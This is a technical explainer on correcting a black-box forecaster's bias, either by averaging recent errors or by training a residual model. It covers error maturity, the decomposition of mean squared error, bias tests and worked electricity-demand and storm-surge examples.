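# Correcting forecast bias: averaging recent errors or learning a model of the error

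## Forecast errors, bias and two ways to correct them

Forecast correction improves a forecasting system's output without changing the system. It compares past forecasts with what happened and uses the pattern of errors to adjust the next forecast. Weather services have done this since the 1970s. Forecast correction is now also used for electricity demand and shop sales, and with large pretrained models that forecast many kinds of series.

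The simplest correction is to add the average of the recent errors to the next forecast. If forecasts of a town's electricity demand have recently been two units too low on average, we add two to the next one. A more complex correction uses a second model to predict each error from circumstances such as the temperature or the day of the week, then adds the predicted error to the forecast. Averaging needs little data and almost no computing. The second model needs more of both and can go wrong in more ways, so it is worth using only if it improves the forecasts more than averaging does.

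### Why people correct a forecaster instead of retraining it

The obvious way to correct a forecaster's regular errors is to fix the forecaster, but the people who see the errors often can't do that or lack the resources to.

The oldest case is a physical simulation, such as a numerical weather model, which computes the coming state of the atmosphere from physical equations. Forecasters can't retrain those equations when one weather station is consistently warmer than forecast. Instead, the US weather service uses a regression that relates the weather observed at a place to the simulation's forecast for it, a technique called Model Output Statistics (MOS). According to *What is MOS?*, an explainer from the service's parent agency, NOAA, the regression draws on the simulation's forecasts, earlier observations, and geographical and climatic data. It removes some of the simulation's systematic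 bias, but not the errors that depend on the weather situation.

Other forecasts come from outside. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) corrects the day-ahead electricity load forecasts that European grid operators publish for seven market zones. Nobody outside the operator can retrain those forecasts. Users also can't retrain pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos and TimesFM when a provider serves them through an interface that returns forecasts but hides the model's weights. Kim and colleagues also point to forecasting models inside regulated or safety-critical systems, which their owners could change, but only with an expensive new round of validation.

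Retraining can also be impractical when one model serves many products or sites. A grocery chain may use a single model to predict sales for hundreds of thousands of store-product combinations, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Corrective Features Help?*, note that tuning a copy for each item is infeasible. Yet the single model repeatedly misses promotions and reacts late when demand shifts. Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction*, describe a case in which many sites share one set of weights, so retraining for one site would change the forecasts at all the others.

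In each of these cases the corrector treats the base forecaster, the model being corrected, as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, sort methods by the access they need. White-box methods change the model's own parameters. Grey-box methods leave the parameters alone but need gradients from inside the model, which show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Black-box methods, including both the average and the second model, need neither kind of access, so they suit a simulation as well as a neural network.

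A correction fits one version of one forecasting system, so an unannounced update by the provider can suddenly make it obsolete. NOAA warns that when the weather service changes its simulation, the regression equations need reworking on a new sample of forecasts.

### Errors, and when they become known

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e = y - f$, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. The example below uses invented figures. A forecaster bought from a supplier predicts a town's electricity demand one day ahead, in megawatt-hours.

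| Day | Weather | Forecast $f$ | Outcome $y$ | Error $e = y - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | hot | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Tuesday | mild | 96 | 94 | −2 |
| Wednesday | hot | 102 | 105 | +3 |
| Thursday | hot | 104 | 108 | +4 |
| Friday | mild | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Many forecasters use the opposite sign. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, defines the error as forecast minus demand, so that a forecast that was too high has a positive error, and it warns that both conventions are in use. The sign matters when the error is used to correct a forecast. Monday's error is +5 in the table but −5 in the textbook's convention. Adding −5 to the forecast of 100 gives 95, which is 10 units off, while the uncorrected forecast was only 5 units off.

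Here, "residual" means the same as "error", but some textbooks use it more narrowly. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, for example, reserves it for a model's errors on its training data. In an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept, these training residuals average exactly zero by construction, however biased the model may later prove to be. A corrector therefore has to learn from errors on outcomes that were not used to train the base forecaster.

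*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines a forecast's origin as the last known data point, from which forecasting begins. The horizon is the time from the origin to the point being forecast. Monday's forecast in the table has its origin on Sunday evening and a horizon of one day. Its error can be computed on Monday night, and is called a matured error from then on.

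Maturity hardly matters when the horizon is one step, but it matters more at longer horizons. A forecaster looking three days ahead issues Wednesday's forecast on Sunday evening. By the time Wednesday's error matures, the forecasts for Thursday and Friday are already out, so Saturday's is the first that can use it. Many systems forecast a whole block at once, such as the next 24 hours, and the complete set of errors then exists only when the block is over. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) states the rule that the errors of a forecast with origin $s$ and horizon $H$ mature only at $s + H$. Metering, verification and data processing usually add further delay.

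An experiment can easily break the rule, which makes the corrector look more accurate than it is. Fentazi and colleagues tested three simple correctors, including a running average of past errors, on 24-step forecasts of a benchmark series of electrical transformer readings. All three beat a baseline that repeats the last observed value when they could use a forecast's full set of outcomes one step after its origin, before most of those outcomes existed, but they did worse than the baseline once they had to wait for errors to mature.

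A matured error may not be final either. Grid operators publish a provisional figure for electricity load quickly and a settled one months later. When Kim and colleagues let their correctors learn from the provisional figures and judged the result against the settled ones, the corrections improved the forecast in four of the seven zones. Learning from the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven.

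### Bias and what it adds to the squared error

Bias is the average error. The five errors in the table sum to 10, so the bias is +2, meaning the forecasts are on average 2 units too low. Conditional bias is the average error under stated circumstances. It is +4 on the three hot days and −1 on the two mild days. Five days are far too few to trust any of these numbers, since errors in a short run can be mostly positive or mostly negative by chance.

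A small bias does not make a forecast good. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and it gives large misses extra weight. The MSE splits exactly into two parts. Write $\bar{e}$ for the average of $n$ errors, and write each error as that average plus its own departure from it, $e_i = \bar{e} + (e_i - \bar{e})$. Squaring and averaging gives three terms, but the cross term is $2\bar{e}$ times the average departure, and departures from an average sum to zero. That leaves

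$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}_{\text{MSE}} = \underbrace{\bar{e}^{\,2}}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - \bar{e})^2}_{\text{variance of the errors}}$$

Squaring the errors in the table gives 25, 4, 9, 16 and 0, which average 10.8. The squared bias is 4 and the variance is 6.8, which add up to the same number. The squared bias and variance add up exactly to the mean squared error only if the variance is calculated by dividing by $n$, not by the $n - 1$ that many statistics packages use by default. HyTEST, a project for testing hydrological models, divides by $n$ in its code for this split for that reason.

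Splitting the MSE into squared bias and variance helps diagnose a model's errors. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) observe in *Mean squared error, deconstructed* that the MSE alone gives little insight into which aspects of a model's performance are good or bad. The split is even more useful for correcting forecasts, because the two parts need different treatment. Adding a constant to every forecast shifts all the errors by the same amount, so it can reduce the squared bias to zero but cannot change the variance.

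*Error measures* illustrates the difference with demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 has no bias and an MSE of 1, all of it variance. A second forecast follows the alternation but is always 0.5 too low, so its MSE is 0.25, all of it squared bias. The biased forecast is more accurate, and adding its average error of 0.5 makes it perfect. Averaging can't improve the flat forecast, because its errors already average zero, but anyone who knew which months were high could correct it completely.

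### The two corrections

The average correction adds the mean of the last $m$ matured errors to the new forecast:

$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i$$

The average may weight recent errors more heavily than old ones, and most of the work in building it is choosing $m$ and the weights.

The other correction adds the output of a residual model, a second model $g$ trained to predict the signed error:

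$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f + g(Z)$$

$Z$ is the information the residual model receives at the forecast origin. Dai and colleagues use the base forecaster's recent inputs together with its forecast. Wang and colleagues also build named features, such as the share of renewable generation in total load, which helps explain errors in electricity price forecasts. The model $g$ can range from a regression with a few coefficients to a neural network.

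Suppose that on Friday evening the forecaster in the table predicts 101 for Saturday, and hot weather is expected. The average correction raises the forecast by 2, to 103. A residual model that had learned only the average error for each kind of weather would raise it by 4, to 105. If mild weather were expected instead, the residual model would lower the forecast to 100, while the average correction would still raise it to 103.

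Correcting the same five days by their average error removes the squared bias of 4 and lowers the MSE from 10.8 to 6.8, which is the variance of the errors. This improves the forecasts for the hot days but makes both mild days worse. Correcting by weather lowers the MSE to 0.8. Both results are too optimistic because each method is tested on the errors it learned from, and the residual model's result is more so because it has fewer errors behind each correction. It uses three for hot days and two for mild days, while the average uses all five. Each circumstance added to $Z$ splits the same errors into smaller groups.

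The average is a $g$ that uses only the recent errors and combines them by a fixed rule. Because those errors keep changing, it can follow a bias that drifts slowly. A residual model may use more information but has to be trained to use it. Dai and colleagues derive that, under squared error, the best possible $g$ is the expected error given $Z$, written $E[e \mid Z]$. If $Z$ includes everything the average uses, this ideal $g$ does at least as well as the average in expectation. In practice, though, it must be estimated from a limited run of noisy errors, and a poor estimate can easily do worse than the average.

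Neither idea is new. Glahn and Lowry defined Model Output Statistics in 1972. Econometricians have long adjusted forecasts by their latest errors, a method called intercept correction, for which Kim and colleagues cite 1996 work by Clements and Hendry. Wang and colleagues call modelling a fixed forecaster's error with a second learner "a classic idea" and credit a 2003 paper by Zhang.

In *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) survey a decade of methods that refine forecasts after a model has produced them. They write that averaging recent errors is easy to implement and scales well, but that such adjustments "cannot fix complex patterns of errors". For complex patterns, they suggest training a second model to predict the difference between outcome and forecast. They call this model a Direct Loss Estimator, although the tool of that name predicts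 only the size of an error, not its direction. They say the approach has "proven effective in practice" and cite two earlier studies in support.

No single constant can correct the forecasts for both the hot days and the mild ones. The case for a second model is less certain, because it depends on the errors containing patterns beyond their average, on the circumstances in $Z$ revealing those patterns, and on having enough history to learn them before they change. If a forecaster's errors are pure noise around zero, any correction unrelated to that noise raises the expected squared error. So the guiding assumption of Jiang and colleagues, that with finished forecasts "there is always room to squeeze more accuracy", cannot hold in general.

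Real forecasters can come close to that case. Kim and colleagues fitted a corrector on held-out data for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster. It improved the forecasts on one benchmark by 7.5% and made them 5.2% worse on another. On the European load forecasts, learned correctors used on their own raised the mean squared error by as much as 102% in the zone where the published forecast was most accurate. The survey's claim that a second model succeeds where an average falls short therefore needs to be tested for each forecaster, starting with its errors.

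## Checking whether the errors can be predicted

A correction can remove only the part of an error that was predictable when the forecast came out. A few lines of algebra show when none of the error is predictable, and give an upper limit on how much any correction can improve the forecast.

### When every correction does harm

Let $X$ be the information the base forecaster uses, and suppose its forecast is already the expected outcome given that information, $f = E[y \mid X]$. The expected error given $X$ is then zero: $E[e \mid X] = E[y \mid X] - f = 0$. Now add any correction $g(X)$ computed from the same information. The new error is $e - g(X)$, and its mean square is

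$$
\begin{aligned}
E[(e - g(X))^2] &= E[e^2] - 2E[e\,g(X)] + E[g(X)^2] \\
E[e\,g(X)] &= E\big[g(X)\,E[e \mid X]\big] = 0 \\
E[(e - g(X))^2] &= E[e^2] + E[g(X)^2]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line takes the average in two stages. Among cases with the same $X$, the correction is a fixed number and the errors average zero, so their product also averages zero. Averaging these zeros over the values of $X$ gives zero. Statisticians say the error is orthogonal to every function of $X$.

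The correction therefore adds its own mean square to the mean squared error. For example, moving each forecast up or down by 2 units raises the mean squared error by 4. This result holds for any $g$, so a more flexible second model doesn't avoid the increase.

Diebold's *Elements of Forecasting* uses the term "unforecastability principle" for the idea that the errors of an optimal forecast should not be predictable from information available when the forecast was made. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) distinguishes full optimality, where none of that information predicts the errors, from partial optimality, where some chosen set of it does not. A forecast can make perfect use of its own inputs and still ignore other useful information. Nobody can test every piece of information, so a check that finds nothing is evidence only about the inputs it tested.

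### The most that a correction can remove

Let $Z$ again be the information the corrector has, which may include things the base forecaster never received. Write $m(Z) = E[e \mid Z]$ for the predictable part of the error and $u$ for the rest, so that $e = m(Z) + u$ and $u$ averages zero for every $Z$. By the same argument as before, $u$ is orthogonal to anything computed from $Z$, so

$$E[e^2] = E[m(Z)^2] + E[u^2], \qquad E[(e - g(Z))^2] = E[(m(Z) - g(Z))^2] + E[u^2].$$

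Subtracting the second from the first gives the improvement:

$$E[m(Z)^2] - E[(m(Z) - g(Z))^2].$$

It is largest when $g = m$, and it turns negative when the correction misses the predictable part by more, in mean square, than the predictable part itself amounts to. The upper limit splits in two, because a mean square is always a squared mean plus a variance, and $m(Z)$ has the same mean as the error:

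$$E\big[(E[e \mid Z])^2\big] = \underbrace{(E[e])^2}_{\text{squared mean error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[e \mid Z])}_{\text{variation with circumstances}}$$

A constant correction can reduce only the first term, while a residual model can reduce both. In the five-day example of the town's electricity demand, the first term is 4 and the second, which comes from the difference between hot and mild days, is 6. Together they make up 10 of the total 10.8. A moving average of recent errors falls somewhere in between, since it can follow a slow drift but can't adjust for tomorrow's weather.

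The first term can be zero while the second is large. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, studies corrections that use only the forecast itself, which meteorologists call recalibration. If inflation averages 3% whenever a forecaster predicts 2%, adding one percentage point to those forecasts corrects them. In Pohle's main illustration, the outcome is a signal plus noise, each with mean zero and variance 1. One forecaster knows the signal but reports it with the wrong sign. The errors average zero, so adding their average changes nothing, but reversing the sign cuts the mean squared error from 5 to 1. Another forecaster always predicts zero. No function of that forecast can improve it, because it never varies and already equals the outcome's mean.

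### Where predictable errors come from

The zero-error condition fails whenever the base forecast isn't the expected outcome given what the corrector knows. This can happen because the base model is misspecified, meaning it has the wrong form. If it fits a straight line to electricity demand and temperature, its forecasts will be too low in very cold and very hot weather and too high in between, so its error can be predicted from the temperature it already uses. The base model may also lack information. Without a holiday calendar, it will predict too much demand on every public holiday, when factories are closed.

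A third source is drift, where a model that was right when it was trained goes wrong because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Hendry (2008) notes in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* that forecasting theory is reasonably well developed for a model that matches the process behind the data in an unchanging world, but much less so for a mismatched model in a changing one. Most people who need to correct a forecaster are in the second situation.

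Errors can also be predictable because the forecaster was minimising something other than squared error. A model trained to minimise absolute error predicts the median outcome, which lies below the mean when a few outcomes are very high. A supplier that loses more from empty shelves than from unsold stock will want forecasts that run high. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows that the best forecast under such unequal costs is biased, by an amount that generally changes over time. Timmermann and Patton show in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* that with unequal costs and a nonlinear process, every standard property of a good forecast can fail. Anyone checking for bias therefore has to decide first which loss matters, because removing the bias helps a user who cares about squared error but hurts one who shares the supplier's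 costs.

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. For example, a central bank may raise interest rates because its own staff forecast high inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster who is unsure how strongly a policymaker will react, and finds that the forecasts are biased and that the errors can be predicted from what the forecaster knew. A correction learned from those errors is safe only as long as the policymaker reacts to the corrected forecast in the same way as to the old one.

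### Does predicting the signed error make sense?

*"You Can't Predict the Errors of Your Model"… Or Can You?* (Mazzanti, 2022) argues that trying to predict the signed error "makes no sense". The article introduces the Direct Loss Estimator and uses this argument to explain why the tool predicts the size of an error instead. Mazzanti imagines 10,000 women in the United States who are all 27, married and working in sales. Their incomes differ, but their inputs to the model are identical, so it must give them all the same prediction, normally the group's mean. The errors within the group then average zero, and a second model with those inputs has nothing to learn.

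This is the orthogonality argument with the same $X$ for both models, and it is correct if its premises hold. Mazzanti states the main premise, that we would be trying to "correct a model that we believe to be the best one". People who correct a black box usually don't believe this. If the base model is misspecified, its prediction for the group isn't the group's mean. A second model that also takes each woman's city as an input can split the group and predict different errors for New York and rural Ohio. If wages have risen since training, errors across the group will be mostly positive.

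In a footnote, Mazzanti accepts that the errors may not centre on zero under a different loss, but argues that predicting them would still be pointless because it would undo the loss function the modeller chose. That objection is sound for a modeller who chose the loss on purpose, but not for a customer who had no say in the loss and buys forecasts trained on absolute error that need to do well on squared error. The article's simulated incomes illustrate the difference between the two losses. Mazzanti gives their mean as \$50,000, but that is the median of the skewed distribution used to generate them, and the mean is about \$51,600. A model trained on absolute error would therefore be about \$1,600 too low on average. Adding the difference would lower its mean squared error, though only by about 1.4%.

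Mazzanti trained a model on signed errors, but used its output to estimate the size of the errors and never added it to a forecast. Whether signed errors are predictable therefore still has to be checked for each forecaster, using its record of past forecasts.

### Auditing the record

The check requires the forecasts as the forecaster issued them, each with its origin, horizon and eventual outcome. Running the current version of a model on old dates is a poor substitute because it may make different errors, and if its training data included those dates, the errors will look too small. Collecting the original forecasts can be tedious. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, had to copy the bank's forecasts by hand from press releases and reports going back to 1999, which gave them between 25 and 45 usable inflation forecasts at each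 horizon.

It is better to check each forecast horizon separately, because the biases can differ in sign. The Bank of Korea's growth forecasts were 0.43 percentage points too low on average when it issued them just after the half-year had ended, and 0.50 points too high when it issued them three quarters ahead. Pooling the errors from these two horizons would hide most of both biases.

**Test the mean error.** The usual standard error of a mean, $s/\sqrt{n}$, assumes independent errors. Forecast errors are often autocorrelated: a forecast that was too low yesterday is likely to be too low today. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, the standard error is approximately

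$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

Suppose 100 errors have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2.5 (invented figures). The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25, so the mean is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which most people would call a bias. If the correlation between successive errors is $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.43 and the mean is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of bias.

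Autocorrelation is unavoidable at longer horizons. Three-day-ahead forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share two days of surprises, so their errors move together even if both forecasts are optimal. Diebold shows that the errors of an optimal $h$-step forecast can be correlated only up to $h-1$ steps apart. Statistical packages offer standard errors that estimate the autocorrelation from the data without assuming that it fades geometrically, such as the Newey–West standard errors that Seong and Lee use. For very short records, Diebold and Lopez suggest a sign test, which checks whether too many errors are positive or negative. The test is valid only for independent errors, so at horizon $h$ they split the errors into $h$ series, each made of every $h$-th error, and divide the significance level for each test by $h$.

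Seong and Lee found no significant average bias in the inflation forecasts at any horizon, but they note that this test can miss bias because positive and negative errors from different conditions may cancel.

**Plotting the errors by condition can reveal biases that the overall mean hides.** The conditions can include time, the forecast itself, and anything else known at the origin that might matter, such as the weekday or the expected temperature. Seong and Lee split the inflation errors by whether inflation was above or below the bank's official target around the time of the forecast. They found that, one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead, the bank predicted too much inflation when inflation was below target and too little when it was above. Both biases were towards the target, and they had cancelled out in the overall mean.

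The result rests on few forecasts. Of those looking three quarters ahead, 15 were made when inflation was on one side of the target and 10 when it was on the other. The split also uses inflation for the quarter in which the bank published the forecast, which wasn't over yet. A correction made in real time would have to use the latest monthly figure instead.

Two mistakes are easy to make at this step. The first is to plot the errors against the outcome. Even the best possible forecast will appear to underpredict high outcomes and overpredict low ones, because the outcome contains the error. If the error $e$ is uncorrelated with the forecast $f$, its covariance with the outcome $y = f + e$ is the variance of $e$, which is positive. A correction can't use this pattern because the outcome isn't known when the forecast is made. The second mistake is to try dozens of conditions and keep the one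 that looks best. Of twenty irrelevant conditions, about one will pass a test at the 5% level by chance, so a condition found this way needs to be confirmed on later errors.

**Run a Ljung–Box test.** This test asks whether the errors resemble white noise, a series with no autocorrelation at any lag. With $T$ errors and $r_k$ as the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart, it computes

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}$$

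and rejects white noise when $Q$ is too large for a chi-squared distribution. For the number of lags $\ell$, Hyndman, in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, cites the textbook advice he gave with George Athanasopoulos: 10 for data without a season, and twice the seasonal period otherwise. The test belongs on one-step errors, given that longer horizons produce autocorrelation anyway.

The test can reject white noise even when little of the error is predictable. With 10,000 errors, a lag-one correlation of just 0.05 adds about 25 to $Q$, enough to reject at the 1% level with 10 lags. But a straight-line prediction from the previous error can explain only a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, here 0.25%. The test can also miss predictable errors. If hot and mild days came in random order, the town's errors could look like white noise and still be almost entirely predictable from the weather forecast.

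**Regress the errors on candidate inputs.** The regression is

$$e = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_p x_p + u,$$

where every $x$ is known at the origin. For a forecast that already makes the best use of those inputs, all the coefficients are zero. The simplest version has the forecast as its only input. Economists usually run the equivalent regression of the outcome on the forecast, named after Mincer and Zarnowitz, and look for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, Seong and Lee estimated a slope of 0.42, even though the mean error was close to zero. When the bank forecast inflation one point higher, inflation on average came out only 0.42 points higher.

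With several inputs, a regression will always fit its own data to some extent, so the score should come from errors it hasn't seen. Cross-validation does this by dividing the record into blocks, fitting on all but one and predicting the one left out. The blocks should be continuous stretches of time, ideally with a gap of one horizon between them, or neighbouring errors will leak information from one to the other. The score is

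$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (e_i - \hat{e}_i)^2}{\sum (e_i - \bar{e}_{\text{train}})^2},$$

where $\hat{e}_i$ is the predicted error and $\bar{e}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error in the fitting blocks. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the regression did no better than that average, and a negative score means it did worse. Since the comparison is with an average, $R^2$ measures what the inputs add beyond a constant correction, which makes it a rough estimate of the second term of the limit as a share of the error variance. It is rough because a linear regression misses nonlinear patterns, and because estimating the coefficients costs some accuracy.

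Even if a model scores well at predicting errors, it is still necessary to check that adding its predictions to the forecasts reduces the forecast error. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) tested this on eight benchmark datasets, on all of which a Ljung–Box test rejected white noise. It trained one error-predicting model on the real sequence of errors and a second on the same errors in shuffled order. The second model scored about as well at predicting its shuffled errors as the first did on the real ones, but adding its predictions to the forecasts did not reduce the forecast error, because it predicted the right values at the wrong times.

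### An audit of five benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran such an audit before building their own correctors. They trained the linear forecaster DLinear to predict the next 96 steps from the last 384, on four series of electrical transformer readings (the ETT datasets) and one of weather measurements, then examined its errors on later data not used for training. They applied the Ljung–Box test to the one-step-ahead errors, but used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to try to predict the average error over all 96 steps. The regression used six summaries of the input window: its mean, its standard deviation, the slope of its trend, the size and relative strength of its seasonal pattern, and the variability of what remained.

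| Dataset | Largest Ljung–Box $p$ (24 lags) | Lag-one correlation $\rho$ | $\rho^2$ | Ridge $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.00004 | 0.089 | 0.8% | −0.744 |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 0.0003 | 0.108 | 1.2% | −0.815 |
| ETTm1 (15 min) | below 0.00001 | 0.225 | 5.1% | −0.366 |
| ETTm2 (15 min) | below 0.00001 | 0.109 | 1.2% | −0.575 |
| Weather (10 min) | 0.008 | 0.675 | 45.6% | −0.149 |

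The test rejected white noise on all five datasets, yet the regression did worse than a plain average on every one. The $\rho^2$ column, which squares the correlations that Kim and colleagues report, suggests that the rejections mean little except on the weather data, the only dataset where the last error is much help in predicting the next.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictable structure lies in the sequence of errors over time and that summaries of a single input window don't capture it. They therefore recommend a corrector that uses past errors. The regression's failure is unsurprising given the orthogonality argument, because DLinear had already been trained to extract whatever a linear model could from the whole window, so six summaries of the same numbers could add little.

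The case for using past errors is weaker than it looks because the two diagnostics had different targets. Correlation between neighbouring one-step errors helps to predict the next step. But the full set of errors from a 96-step forecast is known only after 96 steps, and a correlation of 0.675 that fades geometrically falls almost to zero long before then. Past errors help that far ahead only if some of the error persists, as it does when the level of a series has shifted.

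The summaries could carry a weak signal despite the strongly negative scores. On the hourly series, the regression had roughly 2,200 forecast origins, but each target averages 96 hours, so they amount to only about 23 separate stretches of outcomes. With so little independent data, a regression with six coefficients could score badly even if there were a signal. But a corrector couldn't use a signal too weak to estimate, so the choice of what to build is the same either way.

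Kim and colleagues ran what they call a ceiling test to check whether a better model could have made the summaries useful. Some published correctors are controlled by a short list of numbers, which a separate model is supposed to work out from the input window. Kim and colleagues skipped that model and chose the eight numbers for each forecast using the actual outcome, which no real system would have. They decided beforehand to abandon the design unless this reduced the mean squared error by more than 5% on at least two of the five datasets. With the planned 50 optimisation steps, the largest reduction was 3.76%.

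With 2,000 steps, the improvement exceeded 5% on three datasets and reached 22% on ETTh1. But by then the eight numbers had grown to extreme values, and they were fitted to outcomes that a corrector in use wouldn't have yet. The result is evidence against steering a corrector through a short summary. Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out correctors that take the full input window, and they tested only one base forecaster. They went on to build correctors that learn from matured errors, with a gate to limit the damage when the corrections are wrong.

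Information the base forecaster never had is a more promising input to the corrector than another summary of the data it did have. Wang and colleagues tested this with six pretrained forecasters on six datasets, including electricity prices and shop sales. They gave data such as promotions and forecasts of renewable generation only to the corrector, even when the forecaster could have used them. This cut the error of the weakest forecasters by up to 27%. When a forecaster was already accurate without the extra data, none of the inputs they tried reliably improved its forecasts.

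## Correcting by an average of recent errors

In the average correction, the most recent matured errors $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$, newest first, get weights $w_i$ that sum to one:

$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f + c, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i.$$

A poor choice of errors or weights can make the corrected forecast worse than the original.

### Choosing the errors to average

Each horizon usually needs its own average, because biases can differ in sign between horizons, as they did in the Bank of Korea's growth forecasts. Each average then has fewer errors to draw on. A system that issues 24 hourly values every evening produces only one new error a day for each horizon. Pooling all 24 gives more errors, but the same day's surprises affect them all, so they contain much less information than 24 independent errors. Averaging over small groups of neighbouring horizons is a reasonable compromise.

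Weather services face a similar choice with ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. According to a training page from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, the US global and Navy ensembles each run a single model, so every member gets the same correction, based on the bias of the ensemble's mean. The Canadian ensemble uses different model configurations for its members, so each gets its own correction.

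The mean suits forecasts judged by squared error, but one extreme error can distort it. A single error of 100 among 20 errors moves the mean by 5 and barely moves the median. But the median is noisier on ordinary data. For normally distributed errors, the median of 20 is about as precise as the mean of 13. The median also estimates a different quantity, so if a forecaster makes many small errors in one direction and a few large ones in the other, adding the median error can leave the forecasts substantially biased on average.

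Once the correction is running, every outcome produces two errors, one for the original forecast and one for the corrected forecast. The average should use only the original forecast's errors. Suppose the original forecast is always 10 units too low. Its average error is 10, which is the right correction. Suppose someone instead sets each new correction to the average of the corrected forecast's errors. A correction of $c$ leaves an error of $10 - c$, so the average can settle only where $c = 10 - c$, which is at 5, and half the bias remains however long the system runs. If each new correction is just the last of these errors, it alternates between 0 and 10. It is easy to use the wrong errors when a database keeps only the forecasts that users received.

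Corrected errors are usable if each one adjusts the existing correction instead of replacing it. At a horizon of one step, the rule

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(e - c_{\text{old}}) = (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{old}} + \alpha e$$

contains the corrected error $e - c_{\text{old}}$, yet it is identical to a weighted average of the original errors. At longer horizons the two differ, because the corrected error that matures today reflects the correction in force when the forecast came out. The adjustments then keep responding to a bias that later corrections have already removed. With forecasts 24 steps ahead, any $\alpha$ above about 0.067 makes the correction swing back and forth by ever larger amounts. Storing the original forecasts and averaging their errors avoids the problem.

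### How large the bias has to be

Suppose the original forecast has a constant bias $b$ and its errors vary around that bias independently, with variance $\sigma^2$. Its mean squared error is $\sigma^2 + b^2$. The plain average of $n$ past errors equals $b + \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of $n$ random departures and has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The next error is $b + u$, so after correction it becomes

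$$(b + u) - (b + \bar{u}) = u - \bar{u}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The bias is gone, and the noise in the average has taken its place. The correction pays only if

$$b^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 20$, the break-even bias is $10/\sqrt{20}$, or about 2.2. A forecaster with a bias of 5 has a mean squared error of 125, which the correction lowers to 105. With a bias of 2, the correction raises the error from 104 to 105. With no bias, it raises the error from 100 to 105, an increase of 5%. If the average includes only five errors, that increase is 20%.

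The true bias $b$ is unknown, and the square of the observed average error overstates $b^2$ by $\sigma^2/n$ in expectation. An unbiased estimate of the improvement is therefore the squared average minus $2\sigma^2/n$. This estimate is positive when the observed average exceeds about 1.4 times its standard error, or 3.2 in the example.

Adding only part of the average lowers the break-even point. With a fraction $\lambda$, the mean squared error is

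$$\sigma^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 b^2 + \lambda^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = b^2/(b^2 + \sigma^2/n)$. Adding half the average already helps when $b^2 > \sigma^2/(3n)$, a bias of about 1.3 in the example. It leaves a quarter of the squared bias in place, so it suits biases that are probably small.

### Window length and weights

By these formulas, the longest possible window is best, because averaging more errors reduces noise. But they hold only if the bias never changes. If it jumps, the average of the last $n$ errors still includes errors from before the jump, so after $k$ new errors a share $1 - k/n$ of the jump remains uncorrected.

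Giving recent errors more weight eases the trade-off. A weighted average of independent errors has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$, the same as a plain average of $1/\sum w_i^2$ errors, so $1/\sum w_i^2$ replaces $n$ in the break-even formula.

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute, MET Norway, uses linear weights to correct its forecasts of storm surge, the part of the sea level caused by wind and air pressure. Tedesco, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Correction of Operational Storm Surge Forecasts Using Neural Networks*, give the formula. At each station, the error in hour $t$ is the observed water level $Z$ minus the predicted tide $T$ and the simulated surge $R$:

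$$e(t) = \big(Z(t) - T(t)\big) - R(t), \qquad c = \sum_{j=1}^{120} \frac{121 - j}{7260}\; e(t-j).$$

The divisor is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 120. The newest error gets a weight of 1.65%, and the weights fall steadily to 0.014% for the error from five days ago. If the errors were independent, the weighted average would be as precise as a plain average of about 90 errors. But hourly sea-level errors are far from independent. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours, 90 errors would estimate the average no more precisely than about five independent ones.

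The printed equations in Tedesco and colleagues' paper subtract this average from the simulated surge. Because the error is defined as observed minus predicted, the average has to be added, and subtracting it would double the bias. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but anyone copying the formula should check the sign on a few past forecasts.

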